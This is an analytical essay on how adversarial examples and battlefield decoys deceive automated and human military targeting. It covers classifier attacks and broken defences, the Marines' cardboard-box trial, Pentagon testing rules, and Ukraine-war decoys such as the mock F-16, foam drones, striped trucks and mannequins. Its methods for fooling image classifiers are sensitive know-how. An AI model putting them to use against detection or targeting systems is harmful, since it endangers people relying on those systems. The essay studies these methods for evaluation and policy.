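Compressing the image before the network receives it, as a JPEG file does, affected the attacks more unevenly. It cut the success rate of one rival attack, which changes individual pixels, from 78.1% to 40.0%, but that of the warping attack only from 81.7% to 78.6%. This is probably because compression discards fine detail but preserves a bend in the whole picture. Similarly, the American missile that could reject American flares still chased Soviet ones. An attacker who redesigned the warping attack for each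 defence might do better still.

Research on ordinary photographs has directly tested attackers who adapt to a defence. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences. Seven worked mainly by making the attacker's calculation harder, and redesigned attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more, whose designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Retraining held up better than most defences in the 2018 study, but it only reduced the number of successful attacks.

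Viewing an object from several angles does not necessarily protect a classifier from adversarial patterns. In 2017 some researchers argued that adversarial signs would not be a problem for self-driving cars, because a pattern that worked at one distance and angle would fail as the car moved. In response, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to work from many viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in most of their photographs.

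The reflector study allows a rough calculation for radar. Suppose that software views a vehicle from three directions and accepts the majority answer, and that the attack's success from each direction is independent of its success from the others. An attack that fools 69.1% of single views would then produce at least two wrong answers in 77% of cases, so the extra views would help the attacker unless the wrong answers disagreed. An attacker who had prepared for only a few directions fooled 37.0% of single views, and a majority vote would cut that to 31%. Under these assumptions, voting helps the defender only if the attack fools fewer than half of single views. Lemeire and colleagues scored each view separately, so these combined figures are only illustrations.

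Software can also withhold a label when an image looks suspicious or when different views produce conflicting labels. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples and defeated all ten with examples designed to fool both the detector and the classifier. When detection does work, withholding the label prevents a strike on a bus that would have been mislabelled. But an "unknown" result helps an opponent hide a tank as much as a wrong label would, unless somebody follows up with another sensor.

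A more promising way to fix shortcuts is to reduce the network's use of background. The network in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* separates the vehicle's features from those of its surroundings, and the paper reports that clutter then had minimal effect on the network's output. This should help when a vehicle moves to new ground, but it does not by itself protect against reflectors fixed to the vehicle, because they would become part of the area the network has learned to rely on.

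### The Marines and the cardboard box

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a well-known trial in which Marines tried to defeat a working detector without using mathematics. Its author, Paul Scharre, is a former U.S. Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, and his source was Phil Root, a former DARPA official. Engineers had spent six days improving a robot's ability to detect people by having a group of Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and told the Marines to try to touch it without being detected.

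The eight Marines started about 300 metres away, and the software detected none of them. Two somersaulted the whole distance, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and walked up disguised as the tree. A human guard would have noticed all of them. The software had been trained to recognise people walking, and a person somersaulting or hidden under a box did not look enough like a person walking.

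If each Marine counted as a separate, equally difficult attempt, eight successes out of eight would mean, with 95% confidence, that such tricks work at least 69% of the time. But the attempts were not really separate, since at least two Marines shared a box. Nobody reports, as a control, how often the robot detected a Marine who walked up undisguised on the seventh day, so a poor detector could explain the result as easily as a good disguise. Scharre heard the story from Root, and no published test report supports it.

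It remains useful as an example of an adaptive opponent. The Marines did not know how the network worked, but they had spent almost a week watching what it was trained on, which was enough to guess what its training had left out. Making the adversarial examples above, by contrast, required a copy of the network or a good substitute.

### A change of sensor angle, and a tale about tanks

In December 2021, the news site Defense One reported U.S. Air Force general Daniel Simpson's account of an experimental program that failed with no opponent involved. The program had been trained to detect a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but still assigned about 90% confidence to its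 answers.

The account is brief and doesn't give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the angle may not explain the whole failure. High confidence despite low accuracy is the more worrying result, because a system that leaves doubtful images unlabelled needs its confidence to fall on unfamiliar images. MSTAR images are concentrated at two nearly equal angles, which creates the same risk for networks trained on them.

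A better-known story has much weaker support. In the usual version, the U.S. Army trained a neural network to tell photographs with camouflaged tanks from photographs without them. The network was perfect in testing but failed in use because one set of photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the other on sunny days, and it had learned to distinguish the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the tale, which disagree about the decade, the organisation and even what the network had learned to detect, and found no original report. The project may never have existed. MSTAR provides a better example because almost the same mistake is documented there.

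### What the Pentagon requires testers to do

The main U.S. policy on autonomy in weapon systems, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing and training to provide sufficient confidence that such weapons work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It also requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its set limits of time and place to stop or request operator input.

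The Department of Defense's 2012 edition of the directive mentioned adaptive adversaries but not their countermeasures, so the 2023 text is more specific about what a test should include. But the 2023 text is less demanding about results. The 2012 edition said that testing would "ensure" proper functioning, and Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that edition, calls the new phrase "a softer requirement". The new phrase may also be more realistic, since no finite set of tests can ensure success against countermeasures that nobody has invented yet.

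The directive's glossary lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Operators and commanders must also have training that explains the system's limitations in realistic conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). None of this defines how much testing is needed for "sufficient confidence", which could mean one exercise with a few inflatable tanks, or months in which a separate team studies the system and keeps trying to fool it. The laboratory results support the longer test, because defences that did well against a fixed attack often did badly against the next one.

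The 2023 directive may soon be replaced. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 version appears to be still in force. Gallego (2026), a U.S. senator, wrote to the defense secretary that June to ask how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 text, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change and that updating the directive made sense. Congress has been drafting its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the Senate's version is more detailed than the House's and may or may not pass.

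A GAO survey published in October 2026 gives some evidence of how closely projects follow the Pentagon's existing guidance on AI, which is separate from the directive. The survey covered officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems once they were in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring matters more for these systems than for most equipment, because an opponent may start to deceive them only after they have passed their tests.

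The Pentagon also plans to rely more on field performance when it chooses which autonomous systems to expand and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter saying that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine those choices. In a competition, testers can have Marines try to get past a system with a cardboard box and count exactly how many succeed. Opponents in combat are more determined, but an exact count is seldom available.

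Wrong labels do more harm as people check fewer labels. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the U.S. military foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. In either case, few reviewers could read a radar image well enough to notice that the software had recognised the field instead of the tank.

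## Battlefield reports from Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russia and Ukraine have both used decoys and disguises since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The public evidence consists mostly of short videos, claims by the two armies, manufacturers' statements and analysts' readings of the footage. It hardly ever includes the totals needed to calculate how often decoys work. A video of a drone hitting a wooden gun, for example, does not show how many wooden guns the attackers ignored, or how many real guns the same unit hit that week.

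The videos are also a biased sample. An army that hits a decoy without noticing will count it as a real target, and the side that built the decoy has good reason to keep quiet. Outside analysts can identify a decoy only if it has a visible flaw. The known cases are therefore mostly decoys that attracted a weapon but did not fool analysts who looked closely. Puchalla's aerial photographs of North Vietnam had a similar bias.

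### The F-16 mock-up at Kanatovo

On 26 January 2026, a BM-35 attack drone flown by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatovo, an airfield near Kropyvnytskyi in central Ukraine. The airfield was 180 to 200 kilometres from the front line, and the drone reportedly had a Starlink satellite link that let its operators steer it in real time. Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026) reports that some Russians cheered the apparent loss of an irreplaceable aircraft when the video came out three days later.

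The aircraft was a fake. Its air intake was the wrong shape and its wings drooped. Nobody seems to have established what it was made of. Different reports describe it as inflatable, as made of rubber or wood, and as made of plywood and metal.

Whether the fake deceived the people who attacked it is much less clear. Rubicon's own post called the object a mock-up for training Ukrainian technical crews, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video* (2026), although that article's headline presents the strike as a successful trick. The Russian outlet Life.ru quoted the post the same way in *Российский дрон уничтожил тренировочный F-16 на аэродроме в Кировоградской области* (2026). Russia's defence ministry went further, saying that reconnaissance found a full-size mock-up and that the command confirmed what it was before ordering the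 strike, according to Soha's *Drone tấn công mô hình F* (2026).

Charter 97's *ВСУ обманули россиян, заманив в ловушку с помощью F-16* (2026) reports the opposite, that Ukraine set a trap and leading Russian media boasted of destroying a real fighter. It adds that the Ukrainian air force had not used Kanatovo since a missile strike in July 2022.

Neither version is entirely convincing. Rubicon had three days to study its footage before the video came out, so the caption shows what the unit knew by then but not what the crew believed during the attack. Using a long-range drone to destroy a training aid also seems wasteful, unless the unit wanted to advertise its reach. Life.ru presented the strike as a show of reach, citing experts who thought such attacks could push Ukrainian aircraft further west. As for the other version, an airfield that had been out of use for more than three years was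 an odd place to put a lure meant to fool professionals.

The training explanation has some independent support. The United States has given Ukraine several retired F-16s that can't fly, for ground crews to practise on. Euromaidan Press identifies two of them as the Air Defense Fighter (ADF) variant, the same variant Life.ru names in describing the target. But a real airframe would have had the right air intake, so the object at Kanatovo was more likely a replica, whatever Ukraine used it for.

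The footage evidently misled some people who watched it afterwards. This shows that people watching video can mistake a rough copy for a real aircraft, but not that Rubicon's operators did.

### An imitation Su-25 and other lures for drone pilots

An earlier case is better evidence that decoys work on drone crews. On 30 November 2023, Russian channels released video of a Lancet, a loitering munition with a reported price of $35,000, hitting what appeared to be a Ukrainian Su-25 attack aircraft at Dolgintsevo, near Kryvyi Rih. TWZ's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* (2023) notes that Russian outlets first presented it as a real kill. The footage came from the Lancet's own camera and from a second drone flying high above.

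The decoy stood in a blast pen and had the right grey camouflage, identification panels on the wings and what looked like fuel tanks underneath. Its flaws were harder to see. A tarpaulin covered where the cockpit glass should have been, the engine housings hung below the wings instead of blending into them, and the landing gear looked too light. The tarpaulin alone was weak evidence of a decoy, because crews also cover the canopies of real aircraft in storage.

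The Russians had good reason to believe the aircraft was real, despite its odd engine housings. A Lancet had destroyed a MiG-29 fighter at the same base in September, and in October another had struck a Su-25 that appeared to be real.

The attackers' mistake is still only inferred from how Russian channels presented the video, and it is unclear who made it. According to TWZ, at this range, about 45 miles from the front, the Lancet probably either flew to fixed coordinates or relied on another drone to relay its pilot's commands. If it flew to coordinates, the decoy fooled whoever chose them, perhaps from a reconnaissance image, and the pilot may have had no chance to correct the error.

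Ukraine has also made some doubtful claims. TWZ's *First Russian MiG-29 Claimed Destroyed In Ukraine* questions a video of a strike on a MiG-29 at Kacha, in occupied Crimea. The aircraft was parked on a helicopter pad at a base that had never hosted regular fighter operations, which makes the target suspicious but does not prove it was a decoy.

Ukrainian companies make copies of ground equipment in much larger numbers. The steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replicas of guns and radars to the armed forces. Mykola Oleshchuk, then head of Ukraine's air force, claimed in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit fake Patriot air-defence systems and fake aircraft. Berliner Zeitung reports both statements second-hand. Metinvest's figure covers deliveries and does not show how many replicas reached the front or drew fire.

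Oleshchuk's claim would be useful to Ukraine even if it were exaggerated. A Russian commander who believes that some Patriot launchers are fake has to spend longer checking each one or risk wasting an expensive missile. This gives Ukraine an incentive to exaggerate, so outsiders have reason to want independent evidence.

Much cheaper decoys are meant to fool the pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, who steer by live video from a nose camera. In October 2024, The Telegraph described videos of uniformed mannequins lined up in a wood, one apparently holding a rocket launcher. According to UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів*, the newspaper thought they were probably meant to draw FPV drone attacks, but could not tell whether these particular mannequins would be used at the front. A source in a Ukrainian special unit said Russian forces had increasingly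 used fake soldiers around Kherson since 2022. Ukraine had put out mannequins too, around Kharkiv.

Keir Giles, of the British research institute Chatham House, pointed out that Russian soldiers often play dead when they see an FPV drone. Mannequins could make pilots less sure that any motionless figure is worth attacking, which would protect real soldiers even when no mannequin is nearby. In 2025 the Ukrainian monitoring channel Exilenova+ reported that Russian troops were using mannequins against FPV pilots on a large scale, and that early information suggested trials in the border areas of Russia's Belgorod region. Новини Донбасу's *РФ використовує манекени проти FPV-дронів ЗСУ на фронті*, which carries the report, also mentions that a Lancet had hit a mock-up of a Leopard 2A6 tank in Ukraine's Sumy region. Neither account includes the number of drones wasted.

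### Unarmed drones among armed ones

An air-defence crew usually has less information about a target than a drone pilot does. Its radar shows only an echo, and Russia's unarmed foam drones can imitate the echo of an armed one. In November 2024, the Associated Press' *Operation False Target* described a factory at Alabuga, in Russia's Tatarstan region, that was making hundreds of these decoys alongside armed drones. Some of the armed drones carried thermobaric warheads, whose blast of pressure and heat can penetrate thick walls.

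A person familiar with Russian drone production told the news agency that Russia drew up the plan in late 2022. According to *Операція “Хибна ціль”*, a Ukrainian translation of the investigation on the site Головне в Україні, the aim was to leave defenders completely unsure whether an approaching drone was a deadly weapon or a foam toy. Some of the unarmed drones also had a live camera, so a defender who fired at one could reveal a launcher's position. More powerful missiles often followed once the drones had worn down the defences.

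Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics specialist, told the agency that unarmed drones made up more than half of those aimed at Ukraine. This is the best estimate of their share with a known date, though it is one person's judgment. The similar figure in War on the Rocks two years later comes from unnamed press reports and may just repeat his, so it is poor evidence that the share stayed constant.

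Russia launched at least 1,889 drones in October 2024, 80% more than in August. The Associated Press's *Investigation reveals a Russian factory's plan to mix decoys* used Ukrainian military briefings to calculate that less than 6% of the drones launched since late July had hit a discernible target. The rest crashed, were brought down by air defences or went astray because of jamming.

That percentage makes the defence look better than it was. If half of the drones carried no explosives and none of those counted as a hit, the hit rate for the armed ones was up to about 12%. Either way, there were at most about 113 hits in October, or between three and four a day. An air force that reports the share of all drones stopped will appear to improve whenever its opponent launches more foam decoys.

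There is no published count of the interceptors Ukraine has fired at unarmed drones, so nobody outside the military can calculate the cost exchange. Prices suggest that it has changed. A Western missile costs far more than the drones it might be wasted on, but Ukraine has since developed interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500. Ukraine could miss with three Stings and hit with a fourth for about $10,000.

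The comparison is rough, because $10,000 is only an upper limit on the price of a Russian decoy. Launching even a cheap interceptor at a decoy occupies a crew that might otherwise have been chasing an armed drone. Saturation can therefore still work when it no longer gives the attacker a cost advantage, especially at night, when dozens of drones arrive together.

Ukraine also sends decoy drones into Russia. A commander with the call sign "Vector" told CNN that his forces had sent hundreds of decoys, some empty and others carrying explosives. Dagens, which took the account from another website, adds that Ukraine has jet-powered decoys that look like cruise or ballistic missiles on radar. The stated aims are to use up Russian interceptors and to make radars switch on and reveal their positions. The Kremlin has not commented on these details, and the commander's remarks, reported third-hand,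 are weak evidence that the decoys achieve these aims.

### Dummy missiles on Shahed drones

Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that Russian forces were also fitting replicas of the R-60, a small air-to-air missile, to real Shahed attack drones. Ukraine had first found a Shahed with a real R-60 the year before, according to Adevărul's *Shahed-uri momeală prin care Rusia încearcă să păcălească apărarea ucraineană*, which relays his remarks from the Kyiv Post.

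Some Shaheds carry real R-60 missiles, which endanger the crews of Ukrainian aircraft hunting the drones. A cheap replica can make a drone look equally dangerous, but pilots could ignore the replicas if Russia stopped fitting real R-60s and Ukraine found out.

Beskrestnov named two purposes, to intimidate Ukrainian aircraft and to draw the attention of interceptor units. Russia could gain from both, even though one keeps defenders away from the drone and the other attracts them. A pilot who keeps his distance may let the drone through, while several ground units that all chase the same important-looking Shahed leave other drones alone.

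Beskrestnov assured readers that military pilots knew how to respond, but also said Ukraine needed ways to tell drones with fake missiles from those with real ones. He gave no figures for how many drones carried either kind.

### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, images showed Russian military aircraft parked with car tyres spread over their wings. TWZ thought at the time that the tyres were very likely meant to confuse missile seekers that match their view against a stored image of the target. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, gave a similar explanation in 2024, calling the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of how concealment affects AI targeting. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that she said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

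Her explanation is plausible, since printed patterns have had a comparable effect on car detectors in experiments. But she was describing computer vision models in general, not claiming that tyres had made a Ukrainian missile miss an aircraft, and no published case shows this happening.

Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on the ground at its bases, apparently to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A painting has no height and casts no shadow. It would be most useful against a seeker or a person relying on a single image from above, and much less useful against radar.

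### Striped trucks

In spring 2026, Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on the roads that supply Russian forces, up to 200 kilometres behind the front. By early June, some Russian military vehicles had bold black-and-white stripes. The pattern resembles dazzle camouflage, which navies used in the First World War to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge. People can easily spot a striped lorry, so the stripes make sense mainly as a defence against software.

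Two specialists told RFE/RL that the stripes could work. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, said that a pattern missing from a detector's training images would affect its performance. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint puts vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the software learned from. Neither reported a test on the software Ukraine uses.

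De Cubber also explained why developers can't simply make a detector less selective. Software trained to find military buses should not label school buses as military. Ukraine is attacking trucks on roads that civilians also use, so a detector that accepted any large vehicle in any colour would flag many civilian ones.

The stripes could eventually make military trucks easier to identify. Civilian trucks rarely have them, so once a detector has learned the pattern, the stripes may be a more reliable sign of a military vehicle than dull green paint was. Russia would then have to change the pattern or stop using it. A truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared by the time of the RFE/RL report, though one new design might only reflect a single unit's choice.

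### Mannequins at false firing positions

On 8 November 2026, Exilenova+ published a twelve-second video of roadside positions in occupied Ukraine where mannequins in military gear imitated mobile fire teams, small groups in pickup trucks that shoot at drones with machine guns. Russia had deployed real teams to protect its supply roads, and Ukrainian drones had attacked them in May, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026).

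Exilenova+ said the mannequins were "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026) gave the purpose in its headline and dropped the "likely" when it relayed the channel's explanation. Focus' *Манекени у спорядженні біля доріг*, however, noted that the source did not directly state why Russian troops had put the mannequins there.

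The mannequins may have had other purposes. Exilenova+ had described mannequins as a trick against human FPV pilots the year before, and a mannequin looks the same to a pilot with or without a software-drawn box around it. A false fire team could also deter drones. Ukrainian operators who believe that machine guns cover a stretch of road may send their drones another way, in which case the mannequins would succeed without being attacked.

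The Russian military channel that published photographs of the mannequins wrote that it was hard to say how effective they were. Nobody had published reliable data on their effect when UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) described them, and none has appeared since. A useful study would compare how often drones attacked false and real positions on the same roads. Russia could count the attacks but would have little reason to publish the figures.

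### How far the Hornet chooses its own targets

The argument that the deception is meant to fool AI depends partly on what Ukrainian drones can do by themselves. Most of the reports concern the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000 and that Ukraine has used since spring 2026. Russian military bloggers cited by UNN say that a version called the Hornet-2 has machine vision and can identify targets independently. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and attack a target without human involvement.

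Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, disagrees. Its spokesman told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human", and that AI may help with parts of the process. The drone reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" mode, where an operator selects an object that the software may have flagged and the drone completes the attack alone.

A drone that identifies trucks by itself and then waits for approval would fit both the bloggers' description and Brave1's. Under the ICRC's definition, it would not be an autonomous weapon, because a person had picked the target before the attack began. Brave1's statement does not rule out that the Hornet could also attack without approval, because it describes how Ukraine uses its drones rather than what they can do.

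Both sides have an interest in their version. Bloggers may prefer to blame their army's truck losses on remarkable technology, and Brave1 has good reason to reassure foreign governments that supply weapons. No published test settles the matter. The evidence supports at most that software helps find targets for some Ukrainian drones and that, by Ukraine's account, a person approves each strike.

### What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

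A human reviewer is a better safeguard against decoys than against concealment. If software flags a mannequin, the reviewer may notice that it hasn't moved for ten minutes. But if software fails to flag a striped truck, the reviewer may never look at it.

Suppose that software flags 90 out of 100 plain trucks but only 30 out of 100 striped ones, and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. The reviewer can approve strikes on at most 30 of the striped trucks, even if the other 70 would have been obvious to the naked eye. A person can easily see through the disguise, as Humphreys says, but that helps only if the person is watching the road and not just the alerts.

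The choose-and-forget mode could let one operator oversee several drones at once, RFE/RL notes, so fewer people would be watching the road. An operator with five video feeds will rely heavily on the software to flag which one needs attention. Stripes that fool the software could therefore protect a truck even if Brave1's account of human approval is accurate.

Decoys can also fool reviewers directly, as one probably did in the Dolgintsevo attack. The attackers had footage from high altitude as well as from the Lancet itself, but both came from cameras, and the decoy's maker had worked on how it looked. A second picture from a different angle can expose a badly made wing joint, but it can't show whether there is an engine inside.

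In air defence, the reviewer has even less information to go on. According to the news agency, the crew has a fraction of a second to decide how to use scarce ammunition, and armed and unarmed drones appear as the same blur on the radar screen. Shooting is often the safest choice because ignoring a real Shahed could get people killed, and Russia uses unarmed drones to exploit this.

A pilot who has wasted several drones on mannequins may start to leave motionless figures alone, including soldiers who are playing dead. Training people to look out for decoys reduces strikes on decoys but will probably cause them to miss more real targets, much as raising a sensor's threshold does.

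### A proposal to deceive the whole chain

Most of these tricks try to fool a single stage of targeting, such as a pilot's eyes or a radar. The War on the Rocks contributor who made the fake radio call at Pokrovsk wants armies to deceive the entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision. Units from small sections up to corps would coordinate their decoys, radio traffic and false movements to support the same false story. An enemy who checked a decoy against intercepted radio messages would then find that they matched.

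He borrows part of the idea from reflexive control, a Soviet and Russian practice of feeding an opponent selected information so that the opponent reaches the desired decision by his own reasoning. Magruder's principle, a related rule of thumb, holds that it is easier to strengthen something the enemy already believes than to plant a new belief. The imitation Su-25 fits this principle well because it was at a base where the Russians had already found real aircraft.

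His main recent example is Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian attack of September 2026. A special unit worked to create a picture of the battlefield "that does not correspond to the reality", and the Ukrainians retook the settlement of Nove and the heights near it. Their commander, Andriy Biletsky, called deception a key factor. But by their own account, his forces had also struck Russian jamming equipment and drone pilots and suppressed large numbers of drones. Any of these could have helped them advance, and nobody outside the corps can say how much the deception added.

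The proposal's effect on software is even more speculative. The author suggests that an unfamiliar fake signature may get past a classifier at first, and that even a decoy the classifier rejects may use up some of its capacity or an analyst's time. He calls both ideas hypotheses, and expects the first advantage to be brief because opponents will retrain their classifiers. His claims warrant caution because his company, Fog Defence, develops decoys, but he is unusually open about what he has not observed.

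He acknowledges that cost is a bigger obstacle on the ground than in the air. A decoy meant to waste ammunition should be cheaper than the weapon that hits it, and those weapons have become very cheap.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, without special sensor or explosives | $400 | Ukrainian commander Robert Brovdi, in War on the Rocks |
| FPV drone with thermal camera, 2024 | About $2,500 | War on the Rocks |
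| Hornet attack drone, 2026 | $6,000 | RFE/RL |
| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 | War on the Rocks |
| Lancet loitering munition, 2023 | $35,000 | TWZ |
| Javelin anti-tank missile, 2021 | $216,717 | War on the Rocks |

A $10,000 inflatable vehicle is worth its price if it draws a Javelin missile, but not if it draws a single basic FPV drone, which costs $400. One author calls for disposable electronic decoys that cost a fraction of $400 but has found no record of anyone using them. Making a decoy convincing to several kinds of sensor raises its price.

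He argues that a decoy can still be worth more than the drone it attracts if it changes what the enemy does. That is true of a decoy that draws attention away from a real crossing point for an hour. But this effect is much harder to measure than a price, and a company could make the same argument for almost any decoy that failed to pay for itself.

### Retraining and cross-checking

The most direct response to a new disguise is to retrain the software. Humphreys estimates that a classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint and the software would need retraining again. Repainting one truck takes far less effort than collecting those images, but Russia has to repaint all its trucks, and the more it paints, the faster Ukraine's drones will collect images of them. Ukraine can then copy the retrained software to every drone that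 runs it.

Both countries appear to be preparing for such a cycle. Brave1's spokesman said Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics. In October 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reported that Russia's defence ministry had built a service that gives developers data from the combat use of drones for training AI.

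Combat footage is valuable training data because it shows the disguises an opponent really uses, but people have to label each object as real or fake and can make mistakes. If the Dolgintsevo video had gone into a training set under its first description, the software would have been trained to identify a decoy with a tarpaulin for a cockpit as a real Su-25. A good decoy can therefore corrupt the data meant to help detect decoys, although there is no evidence that this has happened.

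Cross-checking with a thermal camera should expose some decoys, because an ordinary mannequin gives off no body heat and a derelict pickup has a cold engine. The Telegraph reports that some decoys already imitate heat or radar signals, but heating a whole roadside position for days would take power and maintenance that unheated plastic soldiers don't need.

The second sensor also has to be worth its price. According to figures in War on the Rocks, an FPV drone with a thermal camera cost about six times as much in 2024 as a basic one does now, although the lower price excludes some equipment. An army could put the thermal camera on a reusable reconnaissance drone that checks targets for many cheap attack drones. This works as long as the target is still there when the second drone arrives, which is likely for a mannequin but less so for a truck.
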